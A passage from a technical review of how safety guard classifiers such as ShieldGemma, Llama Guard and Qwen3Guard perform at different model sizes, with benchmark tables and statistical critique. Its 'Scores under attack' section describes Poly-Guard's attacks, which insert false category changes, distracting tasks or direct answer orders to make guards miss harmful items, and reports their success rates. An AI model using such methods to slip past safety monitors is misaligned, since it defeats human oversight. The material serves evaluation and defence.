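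It begins by turning every example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouping similar examples into clusters. An existing model then estimates the probability $p(x)$ that example $x$ breaks any of the policies. The team used Gemma 1, the predecessor of Gemma 2, for this. The margin is the distance from complete uncertainty:

$$m(x) = |\,p(x) - 0.5\,|$$

An example that Gemma 1 gives a 97% probability of being harmful has a margin of 0.47, and one at 55% has a margin of 0.05. The team kept the examples with the smallest margins, plus 10% of the high-margin examples in case Gemma 1 had misclassified some of them with high confidence.

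Finally, the method takes examples from each cluster in turn until it has enough. Suppose one cluster has 400 rewordings of one insult left and another has 12 questions about explosives. If the method takes one example from each cluster per round, it will have ten from each after ten rounds. Without this step, the insults would outnumber the questions by more than thirty to one.

Selection makes the number of generated examples a poor measure of useful data. Zeng and colleagues discarded 89% of their pool. If they had generated a million examples, the guards would still have trained on about 10,500, because the limit was how many examples people could label. Adding near-duplicates to the pool would hardly have changed the selection. The 10,500 selected examples may well be more useful than 10,500 random ones, but the team did not report training a guard on a random selection, so the size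 of any benefit is unknown. They also did not vary the amount of data or the generator.

### Three sizes with nearly the same scores

Each guard reads a text together with one policy and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text breaks it. With the settings used in these tests, the score for that policy is

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})}}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})} + e^{LL(\text{No})}}$$

where $LL$ is the log-likelihood that the model gives to each word. The highest score across the policies becomes the overall score for the text.

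The team tested the guards on its own 4,500 test items, about half prompts and half responses, and on two public benchmarks, OpenAI Moderation (1,680 texts) and ToxicChat (prompts from real users). Each cell below gives F1 and then AUPRC. F1 is measured at the threshold that maximizes it for each model on each benchmark. The last column averages the AUPRC on the two public benchmarks.

| Size | Own prompts | Own responses | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Public average (AUPRC) |
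|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.825 / 0.887 | 0.743 / 0.802 | 0.812 / 0.887 | 0.704 / 0.778 | 0.833 |
| 9B | 0.828 / 0.894 | 0.753 / 0.817 | 0.821 / 0.907 | 0.694 / 0.782 | 0.845 |
| 27B | 0.830 / 0.883 | 0.758 / 0.806 | 0.805 / 0.886 | 0.729 / 0.811 | 0.849 |

On the public benchmarks, the 27B guard's average AUPRC is only 0.016 higher than that of the 2B guard, although the model is more than 13 times as large. The 27B guard has a lower AUPRC than the 9B guard on three of the four tests, and its higher public average comes entirely from ToxicChat. On the ShieldGemma team's own tests, the 27B and 2B guards have the same average AUPRC.

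The 9B guard beat the first Llama Guard by 0.108 in average AUPRC on the same two public benchmarks, nearly seven times the gain from 2B to 27B. Llama Guard has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a similar amount of data. But the two guards differ in their base model, policy and training examples, so it is hard to say which of these caused the gap.

Some of the differences between sizes are small enough to be chance. For a proportion near 0.83, measured on about 2,250 items, the standard error is

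$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{2250}} \approx 0.008$$

The F1 gap between the 2B and 27B guards on the team's prompts is only 0.005. The formula for the sampling error of a proportion is only approximate here, because F1 is not a simple proportion of all items. A calculation for F1 itself gives a sampling error of slightly under 0.01, assuming that about 40% of the prompts are harmful and that misses and false alarms are equally common. All three guards read the same items, so some of this error cancels out in comparisons between them, but working out how much would require their verdicts on each item.

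The public benchmarks are not precise enough to settle whether larger guards perform better. *Granite Guardian* (2024), a report on IBM's guard models, counts 522 harmful texts in OpenAI Moderation. A recall of 80% on 522 texts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the AUPRC gap between the 9B and 27B guards on that benchmark is 0.021. Zeng and colleagues claim only that their larger models generalise slightly better, and say this needs further experiments.

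Zeng and colleagues report no jailbreak test by model size. Their training data includes "adversarial" prompts, but these are written to draw out harmful content, like the one about chefs, and need not be disguised. ToxicChat has a separate label for jailbreaks. The *Granite Guardian* team counted jailbreaks as harmful, but Zeng and colleagues describe using only the toxicity label. The flat curve therefore shows ordinary accuracy and does not contradict Anthropic's rising curve.

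### Later tests disagree about which size is better

Other researchers have since compared the 2B and 9B guards and found large differences, sometimes in favor of the larger guard and sometimes the smaller. In *GuardReasoner* (2025), the 9B guard's average F1 on responses was twice that of the 2B guard. In *IntentionReasoner* (2025), the 9B guard caught far more harmful prompts but also flagged more harmless ones. Young, whose test included public jailbreaks, found the 2B guard more accurate, at 62.4% (95% confidence interval 59.9–64.8) against 54.7% (52.2–57.2) for the 9B guard.

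| Test | Measure | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GuardReasoner* | Average F1 on responses | 27.2 | 55.7 |
| *IntentionReasoner* | Harmful prompts caught | 19.9% | 52.6% |
| *IntentionReasoner* | Harmless prompts flagged | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Young | Harmful prompts caught | 44.9% | 32.2% |
| Young | Harmless prompts flagged | 5.7% | 4.1% |

The threshold probably explains much of this. *IntentionReasoner* reports that on OpenAI Moderation, the 2B guard missed 91.4% of the harmful texts and flagged 1.0% of the harmless ones, while the 9B guard missed 7.5% and flagged 19.2%. When Zeng and colleagues chose the best threshold for each guard on the same benchmark, the F1 scores were 0.812 for the 2B guard and 0.821 for the 9B. The smaller guard seems to separate harmful from harmless texts almost as well as the larger one, but to give both lower scores. A developer who used the 2B guard at a standard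 threshold would get a very poor classifier, but could fix most of the problem by lowering the threshold.

The 2B guard's accuracy also depended on the wording of the instructions that surround each prompt. Across the seven versions Young tried, it ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a spread more than twice the gap between the 2B and 9B guards. He did not repeat this test with the 9B guard. The two guards were about equal on his 145 new prompts, at 27.6% and 29.7%. This counts against his suggestion that small models may overfit less, because a guard that generalised better should have done better on new prompts.

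*IntentionReasoner* also reports the closest thing to a test of how guard size affects jailbreak detection. It uses WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised requests. The 2B guard caught 22.0% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, while the 9B guard caught 39.9% and flagged 1.9%. The larger guard may be better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, or the difference may be just another effect of the threshold. Comparing the two guards at the same false positive rate would show which explanation is right.

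The 9B and 27B guards' scores are closer to each other. In *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), the 27B guard scores higher than the 9B guard on all five text benchmarks for responses, but lower on seven of the nine for prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reprints scores from Alibaba's Qwen team in which the 27B guard averages an F1 of 65.6 on six response benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the 9B guard. Tripling the size may help a little with judging responses, but there is no sign that it helps with prompts.

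### Why the curve might be flat

There are several possible explanations, and nobody has tested them on these models.

The guards may have had too few training examples for a large model to show its advantage. *TRACE* lists 10,500 for ShieldGemma, compared with 86,759 for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard from the Allen Institute for AI, and 514,617 for one of NVIDIA's guards. But Cunningham and colleagues' result with a single retrained layer suggests that a large model's advantage might appear without much new data, though they used about 70,000 prompts. Training all three ShieldGemma sizes on several amounts of data would show whether their results diverge as the data grows.

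Label noise could also hide differences between sizes. If one in ten test labels is wrong, even a perfect classifier will score only about 90% accuracy, and good classifiers of different sizes will have similar scores below that limit. Cluster-margin selection may make this worse because it picks texts that Gemma 1 classified with low confidence, and people are likely to disagree about many of them too. The test items came from the same selection as the training items, so the noise would affect both. The three raters' individual votes would show how often they disagreed.

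The public benchmarks also use different policies from ShieldGemma's. OpenAI Moderation has a separate self-harm category, which the guards do not directly predict. Its texts come from web pages rather than chats, so the team had to treat each one as an answer to an empty prompt. A larger model that follows ShieldGemma's policy more faithfully may not score any higher on a benchmark that uses a different policy.

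Other tests show how large the effect of policy mismatch can be. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the 27B guard flagged only 6% of English prompts asking for misinformation, and none in Igbo, but the six harm types in its policy don't include misinformation. The 2B and 9B guards also caught almost nothing in *Poly-Guard*, which tests specialised policies. In the same benchmark, a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard outscored an 8-billion-parameter one. Policy mismatch can't explain the flat results across model sizes on the ShieldGemma team's own test set, though, because the raters there applied ShieldGemma's policy.

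The training settings are another possible explanation. All three sizes trained at the same learning rate for 4,000 steps with 16 examples per step, or roughly six passes through 10,500 examples. These settings may have suited the 2B model best.

Another possibility is that size helps mainly with disguised requests, as Anthropic's results suggest, and that ordinary prompts are too easy to show the benefit. This seems at least as likely as the other explanations, since it would explain why two careful experiments had different results.

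### A guard with 0.3 billion parameters

By 2026, much smaller guards had outscored the largest ShieldGemma on public benchmarks. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of the largest ShieldGemma's size. It is an encoder, a language model that reads the whole text in both directions at once and does not generate text. The input includes the names of the possible labels as well as the text to be classified, and a small extra network scores every label in a single pass. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", the labels cover 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies.

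The team compared it with six larger guards on five prompt benchmarks and four response benchmarks:

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 87.7 | 82.7 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8B | 84.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 82.5 | 70.8 |
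| ShieldGemma | 27B | 69.6 | 66.5 |

The largest guard has the lowest average on both tasks. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that data quality, training strategy and specialisation matter more than scale. The table shows that a small guard can beat a much larger one, but, like other rankings of released guards, it is weak evidence about the effect of size.

The gap between GLiGuard and ShieldGemma also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Two of the five prompt benchmarks, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful prompts in the versions that *Granite Guardian* describes, so F1 depends on recall $R$ alone:

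$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

ShieldGemma scored 57.3 on HarmBench, which means it caught about 40% of the prompts. GLiGuard scored 99.0, which corresponds to about 98%. A guard that flagged everything would score 100. GLiGuard also has an advantage on a third benchmark, WildGuardTest, because it trained on the companion dataset, WildGuardTrain.

On the remaining two benchmarks, GLiGuard leads by 13.6 points (Aegis 2.0) and trails by 11.5 (OpenAI Moderation). ShieldGemma's 80.5 on OpenAI Moderation equals the best-threshold F1 that Zeng and colleagues published, so it probably comes from a threshold chosen for that benchmark, an advantage GLiGuard did not have. All nine ShieldGemma scores match those in *HaloGuard 2.0*, so the two papers probably report the same measurements and are not independent evidence.

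Zaratiana and colleagues chose GLiGuard's decision rule by comparing several on these same benchmarks. The rule marks a text as unsafe if the model predicts the unsafe label or any harm category. It raised the prompt average by only 0.7 points and left the response average unchanged, so it hardly affects the ranking.

Comparing GLiGuard with WildGuard is more informative because both trained on WildGuardTrain. WildGuard is more than 20 times larger, yet their averages differ by only 0.3 points on each task. The comparison is imperfect because their architectures differ and GLiGuard also trained on category labels that GPT-4.1 added. Still, the small difference is consistent with the ShieldGemma result that extra parameters improve performance only slightly on ordinary benchmarks.

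The small guard is also faster. On one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, it took 26 milliseconds to check a 64-token text, while ShieldGemma 27B took 85. For a 1,024-token text, the small guard took 73 milliseconds and ShieldGemma 27B took 314.

Zaratiana and colleagues examined GLiGuard's errors and found many doubtful labels in the benchmarks. For example, the benchmarks label "How much is a fatal dose?" as safe and "Yes, that is the one." as unsafe, presumably because of a conversation that isn't included in the guard's input. The real failures included harmful requests hidden inside long fictional stories and role-play, which are common forms of jailbreak. The nine average scores provide very little evidence about whether a larger guard would catch more of these requests.

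## Llama Guard: comparing versions from 1 to 12 billion parameters

Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, is the largest in a series of guards that Meta has released since 2023, but it had lower average F1 scores than the 0.3-billion-parameter GLiGuard in the comparison above. Meta changed the base model, the harm categories and the training data from one release to the next, so sorting the guards' scores by size would mostly show how Meta's methods developed, not the effect of size. Only the 1B and 8B guards of version 3 come close to a size comparison, because they belong to the same generation.

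### What changed besides size

| Guard | Year | Base model | Harm categories | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 | |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | Categories based on a standard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Seven languages besides English; misuse of search and code tools |
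| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Small enough for phones |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | 14 | Several images per prompt |

*Llama Guard* explains how Meta built version 1. The team took the opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset of conversations and had an internal Llama model answer them, sometimes complying and sometimes refusing. Meta's own red team then labelled the prompts and answers. This produced 13,997 labelled examples, and the team used three quarters of them for training. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about planning crimes but only 89 about self-harm. The team built the guard on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models because it would be easier and cheaper to run. They did not report training a guard on either of the others.

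A small experiment on data volume fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 7B on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to perform about as well as the plain model with all of it. Both models had the same number of parameters, so the advantage came from Llama Guard's earlier training, even though its examples followed a different policy from ToxicChat's.

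Version 3 added more synthetic data. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Llama 3 wrote answers based on web search results, and a language model wrote safe and unsafe requests to a code interpreter (a tool that lets a chatbot run programs). A model without safety training then carried out those requests. Meta chose borderline safe examples to reduce false alarms. So the guard, the subjects it covered and the models that wrote its training data had all changed since version 1.

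Meta fine-tuned the 1B guard from Llama 3.2 1B, according to *Llama Guard 3 1B*. Meta made that base model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing parts of the network) and then training what was left to imitate larger Llama models. The 1B guard's base model is therefore a compressed relative of the 8B guard's, which may make the 1B guard better than a 1B model trained from scratch. Meta also released a smaller variant for phones, with more of the network removed and the remaining weights stored in 4 bits each. It takes up about 440 megabytes, roughly a seventh of the 1B guard's size, and did about as well in Meta's own tests.

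Version 4 is also a pruned model. Its parent, Llama 4 Scout, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each of the relevant layers contains several sub-networks called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router sends each token to some of sixteen others. *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that Meta deleted the routers and all sixteen routed experts, kept the shared one, and did no further pretraining. Parameter count is a poor guide to the resulting model's capability, because the shared expert was trained to work alongside the others and may well know less without them than an ordinary model of 12 billion parameters.

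Meta trained version 4 on the training data for the 8B guard and for *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, an earlier guard for images. It also added prompts with several images and more text in other languages, some of it written by people and some translated. About three quarters of the final mixture was text only. If version 4 does better than version 3 on a test, the cause could be the base model, the added data or the extra parameters.

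### Versions 1 to 3 on the same benchmarks

*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) used Llama Guard 3 to label training data for a new small classifier, and compared that classifier with the first three versions of Llama Guard. Each cell below gives F1 and then AUPRC. OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat test classifiers on prompts alone, while the other two benchmarks use prompts together with answers.

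| Version | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7B) | 0.752 / 0.845 | 0.582 / 0.700 | 0.501 / 0.807 | 0.479 / 0.720 | 0.579 / 0.768 |
| 2 (8B) | 0.814 / 0.882 | 0.423 / 0.437 | 0.861 / 0.895 | 0.687 / 0.783 | 0.696 / 0.749 |
| 3 (8B) | 0.806 / 0.887 | 0.486 / 0.482 | 0.855 / 0.900 | 0.685 / 0.813 | 0.708 / 0.772 |

Llama Guard's average F1 rose by 0.13 between versions 1 and 3, although the model grew only from 7 to 8 billion parameters. This is far more than ShieldGemma gained from becoming 13 times larger. Llama Guard's average AUPRC rose by only 0.004.

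The threshold accounts for part of the difference between the two metrics. On HarmBench, version 1 had an F1 of 0.501 but an AUPRC of 0.807, so it ranked harmful answers above harmless ones fairly well but probably flagged too few harmful answers. Version 3 raised the F1 by 0.354 and the AUPRC by 0.093. As with the 2B ShieldGemma guard, a lower threshold would probably have narrowed the F1 gap.

Without ToxicChat, ranking improves, with average AUPRC rising from 0.791 for version 1 to 0.867 for version 3. On ToxicChat, AUPRC falls from 0.700 to 0.482, which cancels nearly all of the gain in the overall average. The fall happened between versions 1 and 2, when Meta switched to new harm categories. The switch may have caused it, but the base model and the data changed at the same time.

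Comparing scores from different papers is even riskier. On ToxicChat, Meta measured an AUPRC of 0.626 for version 1, while Lee and colleagues measured 0.700. This gap is more than twice as large as the one between the 2B and 27B ShieldGemma guards on the same benchmark. The two teams may have used different instructions or different editions of ToxicChat. Instructions alone can make a difference of this order. When Meta added OpenAI's category descriptions and a few examples to version 1's prompt, the guard's AUPRC on OpenAI Moderation rose from 0.837 to 0.872.

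Meta compared Llama Guard 4 (12B) with Llama Guard 3 (8B) on its own test set, where both judged a chatbot's answers. In English, version 4 caught 69% of harmful answers and flagged 11% of harmless ones. The figures for version 3, calculated from the changes Meta reports, are about 65% and 14%. Since version 4 caught more harmful answers and raised fewer false alarms, a different threshold can't explain the improvement.

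In the seven other languages, however, recall fell by 2 points and F1 did not change. The largest gain was on prompts with several images, where F1 rose by 17 points, but the older image guard could only read the last image in each prompt. Extra parameters would presumably have helped in every language, while new training data helps mainly with the material it covers. The pattern therefore fits new training data slightly better as an explanation, although Meta also added multilingual data.

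### Poly-Guard's comparison of small and large guards

*Poly-Guard* tests all five guards in the table of releases above. It takes over 1,000 safety rules from more than 150 policy documents published by companies, regulators and professional bodies. Language models with little or no safety training wrote examples that broke each rule, and each example was then rewritten into a harmless one on the same topic. The resulting dataset has more than 100,000 items, about half of them harmless, in eight domains. The results table gives F1 scores out of 100. For the first three domains, which *Poly-Guard* splits into parts, it gives the average of the parts.

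| Domain | Version 1 (7B) | Version 2 (8B) | Version 3 (1B) | Version 3 (8B) | Version 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 34.7 | 55.4 | 46.8 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| General regulation | 14.6 | 56.1 | 50.7 | 34.9 | 5.7 |
| Human resources | 21.5 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 27.1 | 38.1 |
| Finance | 23.7 | 64.6 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Law | 11.8 | 62.2 | 48.1 | 44.2 | 56.6 |
| Education | 15.2 | 44.7 | 46.0 | 28.6 | 33.5 |
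| Code generation | 28.3 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 61.9 | 88.0 | 51.8 | 81.6 | 83.5 |

Larger versions do not consistently score higher. The 12B version scores highest on social media but lowest on general regulation, which covers the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Version 2 scores highest in six of the eight domains.

On the rules of Instagram, which Meta owns, the series improved steadily, mostly by covering more kinds of harm. Average F1 over 23 categories of harm rose from 0.294 for version 1 to 0.605 for version 4, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. The F1 score for hate speech, which version 1 already covered, peaked at 0.777 with version 3 and fell to 0.734 with version 4.

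The paper also compares two pairs of guards to test the effect of size. The 1B Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8B (0.485 against 0.423), as did IBM's 3B Granite Guardian than the 5B (0.774 against 0.749). The comparison excludes ShieldGemma because its scores were so poor. The paper concludes that scale alone doesn't guarantee better moderation, and suggests that smaller guards trained on comprehensive safety data may be more effective as well as cheaper.

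The Llama Guard result looks very different next to the score that random guessing would get. If a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, F1 depends only on the two rates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{1 + \text{TPR} + \text{FPR}}$$

If a guard guesses, it flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate, so its TPR and FPR are equal. If it flags half of everything, its F1 is 0.5. If it flags everything, its F1 is 0.667, which is higher than the 8B guard's F1 in seven of the eight domains.

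The 1B guard's F1 scores are almost exactly what random guessing would produce. On messaging platforms it caught 44.1% of harmful items and scored 46.7, while flagging items at random at that rate would score 46.9. In cybersecurity it caught 53.3% and scored 51.8, compared with 51.6 for guessing. In all twelve published pairs of detection rate and F1 for this guard (counting the parts of divided domains separately), the F1 is within one point of the guessing score.

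The 8B guard did much better than guessing in two domains. In cybersecurity it caught 69.8% of harmful items, and its F1 of 81.6 at that recall implies a false-alarm rate of around 1%. On social media it caught about half of the harmful items and flagged roughly 12% of the harmless ones. It was close to guessing in the other domains, except law and the EU's AI Act, where it did worse. These false-alarm rates are estimates, because the published scores seem to be averages over many categories.

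The 8B guard had a lower average F1 than the 1B guard, mainly because it flagged very little in some domains. In code generation, it caught only 7.5% of harmful items. On a balanced test, F1 falls sharply when a guard misses most harmful items, but much less when it flags half of all items. The 1B guard would be unusable in real traffic if it behaved as it did in these tests.

A mismatch between the guard's policy and the benchmark's labels probably explains the 8B guard's poor results in law and finance. The default policy in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* forbids any specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a guard that follows it will flag plenty of text that the benchmark counts as harmless. Version 2's high score in law seems to have a similar cause. It caught 86.6% of the harmful items, but flagging items at random at that rate would have given a slightly higher F1.

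These results give little support to the claim that broad safety data can make up for size. The experiments did not vary any guard's training data or measure how broad it was. Nothing suggests that the 1B guard had broader data than the 8B guard, and the 1B guard's policy covers one category fewer. If anything, the 8B guard did better, because it could tell harmful items from harmless ones in two domains and the 1B guard could not do so in any. But the 1B guard's scores were close to chance in every domain, which may mean the guard was set up incorrectly, for example with the wrong prompt format, so they are weak evidence either way.

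The Granite Guardian pair is a more believable case of a small guard doing well, since both guards did far better than guessing in most domains. But the two differ only slightly in performance and in size. Part of the 3B guard's lead may also come from a lower threshold, since it tends to flag more of both harmful and harmless items. On messaging platforms it caught 81.6% of harmful items, compared with 65.5% for the 5B, but by the formula above it also flagged roughly 48% of harmless ones, compared with 23%.

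### Scores under attack

These figures don't measure robustness, because the items were undisguised. *Poly-Guard* has a separate set of attacks that add text to harmful items to mislead the guard. Some additions claim that the list of risk categories has changed, some give the guard an unrelated reasoning task, and some directly order it to give a particular answer. *Poly-Guard* then refines the attacks with PAIR and AutoDAN, two automated methods that repeatedly rewrite an attack using a model's feedback.

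They tried these attacks on the five guards they considered most advanced, using only items that all five had flagged when undisguised. An attack succeeded if the guard no longer flagged the item. The five included neither a Llama Guard nor the smaller Granite Guardian, so the test provides no evidence on size, but it does show that ordinary accuracy can be a poor predictor of robustness.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded |
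|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 92.8% |

WildGuard (7 billion parameters) and Granite Guardian (5 billion) had similar average F1 scores on undisguised items, about 0.72 and 0.75, but the attacks worked more than four times as often on Granite Guardian. A likely reason is that WildGuard's training data included disguised prompts. The small difference in size is unlikely to explain the gap, since size had little effect on the ShieldGemma scores.

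da Cruz Filho and colleagues did test both sizes of Llama Guard 3 on hostile prompts. Their adversarial set consisted of 3,000 harmful prompts from ALERT, a public benchmark. They also used 1,176 plainer harmful prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark based on the MLCommons categories, and their 600 harmless prompts, many of which look suspicious. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for seven categories of harm. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

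| Measure | 1B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, plain prompts | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) |
| Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |

The two guards were indistinguishable on both sets of harmful prompts, but the 1B guard raised more than twice as many false alarms. If it were adjusted to match the 8B guard's false-positive rate, it would catch fewer harmful prompts, so the 8B guard would probably be ahead on adversarial prompts too, though the published scores don't show by how much. Anthropic's larger classifiers had a similar advantage on difficult chemistry.

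Macro-F1 also differs slightly from robustness, because a guard loses points for flagging a harmful prompt under the wrong category, even though a real system would still have blocked the prompt. On the plain prompts, the 8B guard scored 0.775 for physical harm and the 1B only 0.610, while for hate and defamation the 1B scored 0.634 and the 8B 0.513. These differences largely cancel out in the average. The 8B guard flagged 73.6% of all its harmful test prompts when any category counted, but the team did not publish this figure for the 1B.

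ALERT is a fixed collection, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues treat jailbreak detection as a separate problem that their classifiers are not designed to solve. Their result is therefore evidence about robustness to hostile phrasing, not to adaptive attacks.

Meta makes a similar division for the 12B Llama Guard 4. The scores in its model card measure ordinary accuracy, and Meta warns that attacks may get past the guard. To detect such attacks, it recommends Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate classifier with 86 million parameters. Developers who follow this advice use Llama Guard 4 to judge the content and a model about 140 times smaller to recognise the attack.

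## Qwen3Guard and other guard families of 2025 and 2026

Several newer guard families allow a cleaner comparison of classifier sizes than Llama Guard does, because their developers released two or three sizes at once and trained them on the same data. Some also used over a million training examples, far more than ShieldGemma had. The larger guards usually score one to three F1 points higher than the smaller ones on ordinary prompts, and their advantage is greater on harder material. The evidence on false alarms is mixed, and there is very little evidence on jailbreaks.

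### Qwen3Guard: 1.19 million examples at three sizes

Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3Guard from its Qwen3 chat models, at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, some written by people and the rest by language models. That is over 100 times as many as ShieldGemma's 10,500.

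The team started with a few example prompts for each category of harm and had language models write more, often around a given keyword such as "TNT". They also generated pairs of similar sentences with opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. For harmful answers, they used models without chat training, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Base. They then translated examples into 15 more languages.

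Several Qwen models labelled the data by vote. The votes had an F1 above 0.9 on a small set that people had labelled, so some of the labels were still wrong, and the team revised them in two steps:

- They split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. These models judged the other half, and where they disagreed, the example got a third label, "controversial".
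- They split the data again and used models trained on one half to correct the labels in the other, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

The first step relies on the effect of label balance. Doubling the proportion of safe examples made the guard more permissive, so it passed borderline texts that it had flagged before. An experiment on data volume therefore also shifts the guard's effective threshold if the added data changes the balance of labels.

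The table shows the average F1 at each size.

| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English responses | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Chinese responses | 84.9 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| Responses in 17 languages | 74.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 |

Most of the improvement comes between 0.6B and 4B. Going from 4B to 8B adds less than a point on every test except the prompts in 40 languages, and the 8B guard scores slightly lower on two tests. The 0.7-point gain on English prompts is doubtful because Zhao and colleagues give the 4B guard's score on WildGuardTest, one of the seven benchmarks, as 85.6 in one place and 88.4 in another. With the higher figure, the 4B guard's average would be 89.7, and the 8B guard would lead by only 0.3 points.

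The scores are also somewhat inflated at every size, because for each benchmark the team counted "controversial" verdicts as unsafe or as safe, whichever gave the better F1. A developer can't make that choice without the correct labels. Counting controversial verdicts as unsafe on every benchmark gives an average F1 on English prompts of 84.7 for the 0.6B guard and 86.2 for the 8B, so the gain from size is about 1.5 points instead of 1.9.

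Size seems to help most in languages with little training data. On the multilingual prompts, the 8B guard beats the 0.6B guard by 1.9 points in English but by an average of 11.7 points across the 30 least-represented languages. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, which suggest that a larger model's advantage comes from what it learned in pretraining. However, the prompt benchmark, RTP-LX, is a collection of toxic prompts, so a guard can raise its F1 just by flagging more. On the multilingual responses, the gain is about the same in English (3.2 points) as in the eight languages grouped as "others" (4.0).

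Correcting the labels helped about as much as doubling the model's size. The second revision step raised the 4B guard's average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on whether prompts or responses were tested and how "controversial" verdicts were counted.

The team also released a streaming version, in the same three sizes, that scores a response token by token as the chatbot writes it. The 8B streaming guard does slightly worse than the 4B in English, with an average F1 of 88.3 against 89.1 on prompts and 81.1 against 81.8 on responses. It does better on the multilingual tests, by 2.5 points on prompts and 0.3 on responses.

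All these benchmarks mainly measure ordinary accuracy. Zhao and colleagues warn that sophisticated, targeted attacks may get past their guards, and the 8B guard's poor results on Young's new prompts are a reason to take that warning seriously.

### Five families on prompts, reasoning traces and answers

Many recent chatbots work through a problem in a written reasoning trace before they answer. The trace can contain dangerous instructions even if the final answer is a refusal. *TRACE* tests whether guards detect such instructions. It uses 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful ones come from S-Eval, a safety benchmark, and the harmless ones from WildChat. Four models, two with their refusal behaviour removed, responded to the prompts, which gave 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and answer. Three large language models labelled each part by majority vote, and people labelled the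 cases where the models could not quote valid evidence.

The 18 guards tested include five families with at least two sizes. Three of these families appeared in 2025 or 2026. Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million prompt-response pairs. It is unrelated to the *Poly-Guard* benchmark. YuFeng-XGuard is another Alibaba family built on Qwen3, and its guards output explanations with their verdicts. The table gives F1 for the smallest and largest guard tested in each family.

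| Family | Sizes | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B → 8B | 48.4 → 73.1 | 52.9 → 63.1 | 51.0 → 66.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B → 9B | 49.4 → 60.5 | 53.9 → 59.0 | 50.4 → 57.9 |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B → 8B | 83.5 → 91.2 | 65.9 → 82.6 | 68.7 → 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B → 8B | 85.5 → 88.4 | 71.8 → 75.7 | 81.5 → 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B → 8B | 88.2 → 88.3 | 76.6 → 84.3 | 81.7 → 86.1 |

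*TRACE* concludes that a larger base model consistently improves detection within a family. The overall scores support this, although YuFeng-XGuard's gain on prompts is a negligible 0.03 points. The results for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are weaker evidence, because the smaller guard in each family has done badly at its standard settings in other tests, for reasons that may have little to do with size.

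In the three newer families, increasing classifier size helps more with reasoning traces than with prompts. PolyGuard gains 16.7 points on traces and 7.6 on prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard gains 7.7 on traces and nothing on prompts. Traces are long and informal, and a model may discuss a dangerous method in order to reject it, so a guard has to follow the argument rather than just spot a topic. This supports the idea that ShieldGemma's scores stayed flat as size increased because ordinary prompts are too easy to reveal a larger model's advantage.

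### Encoded requests

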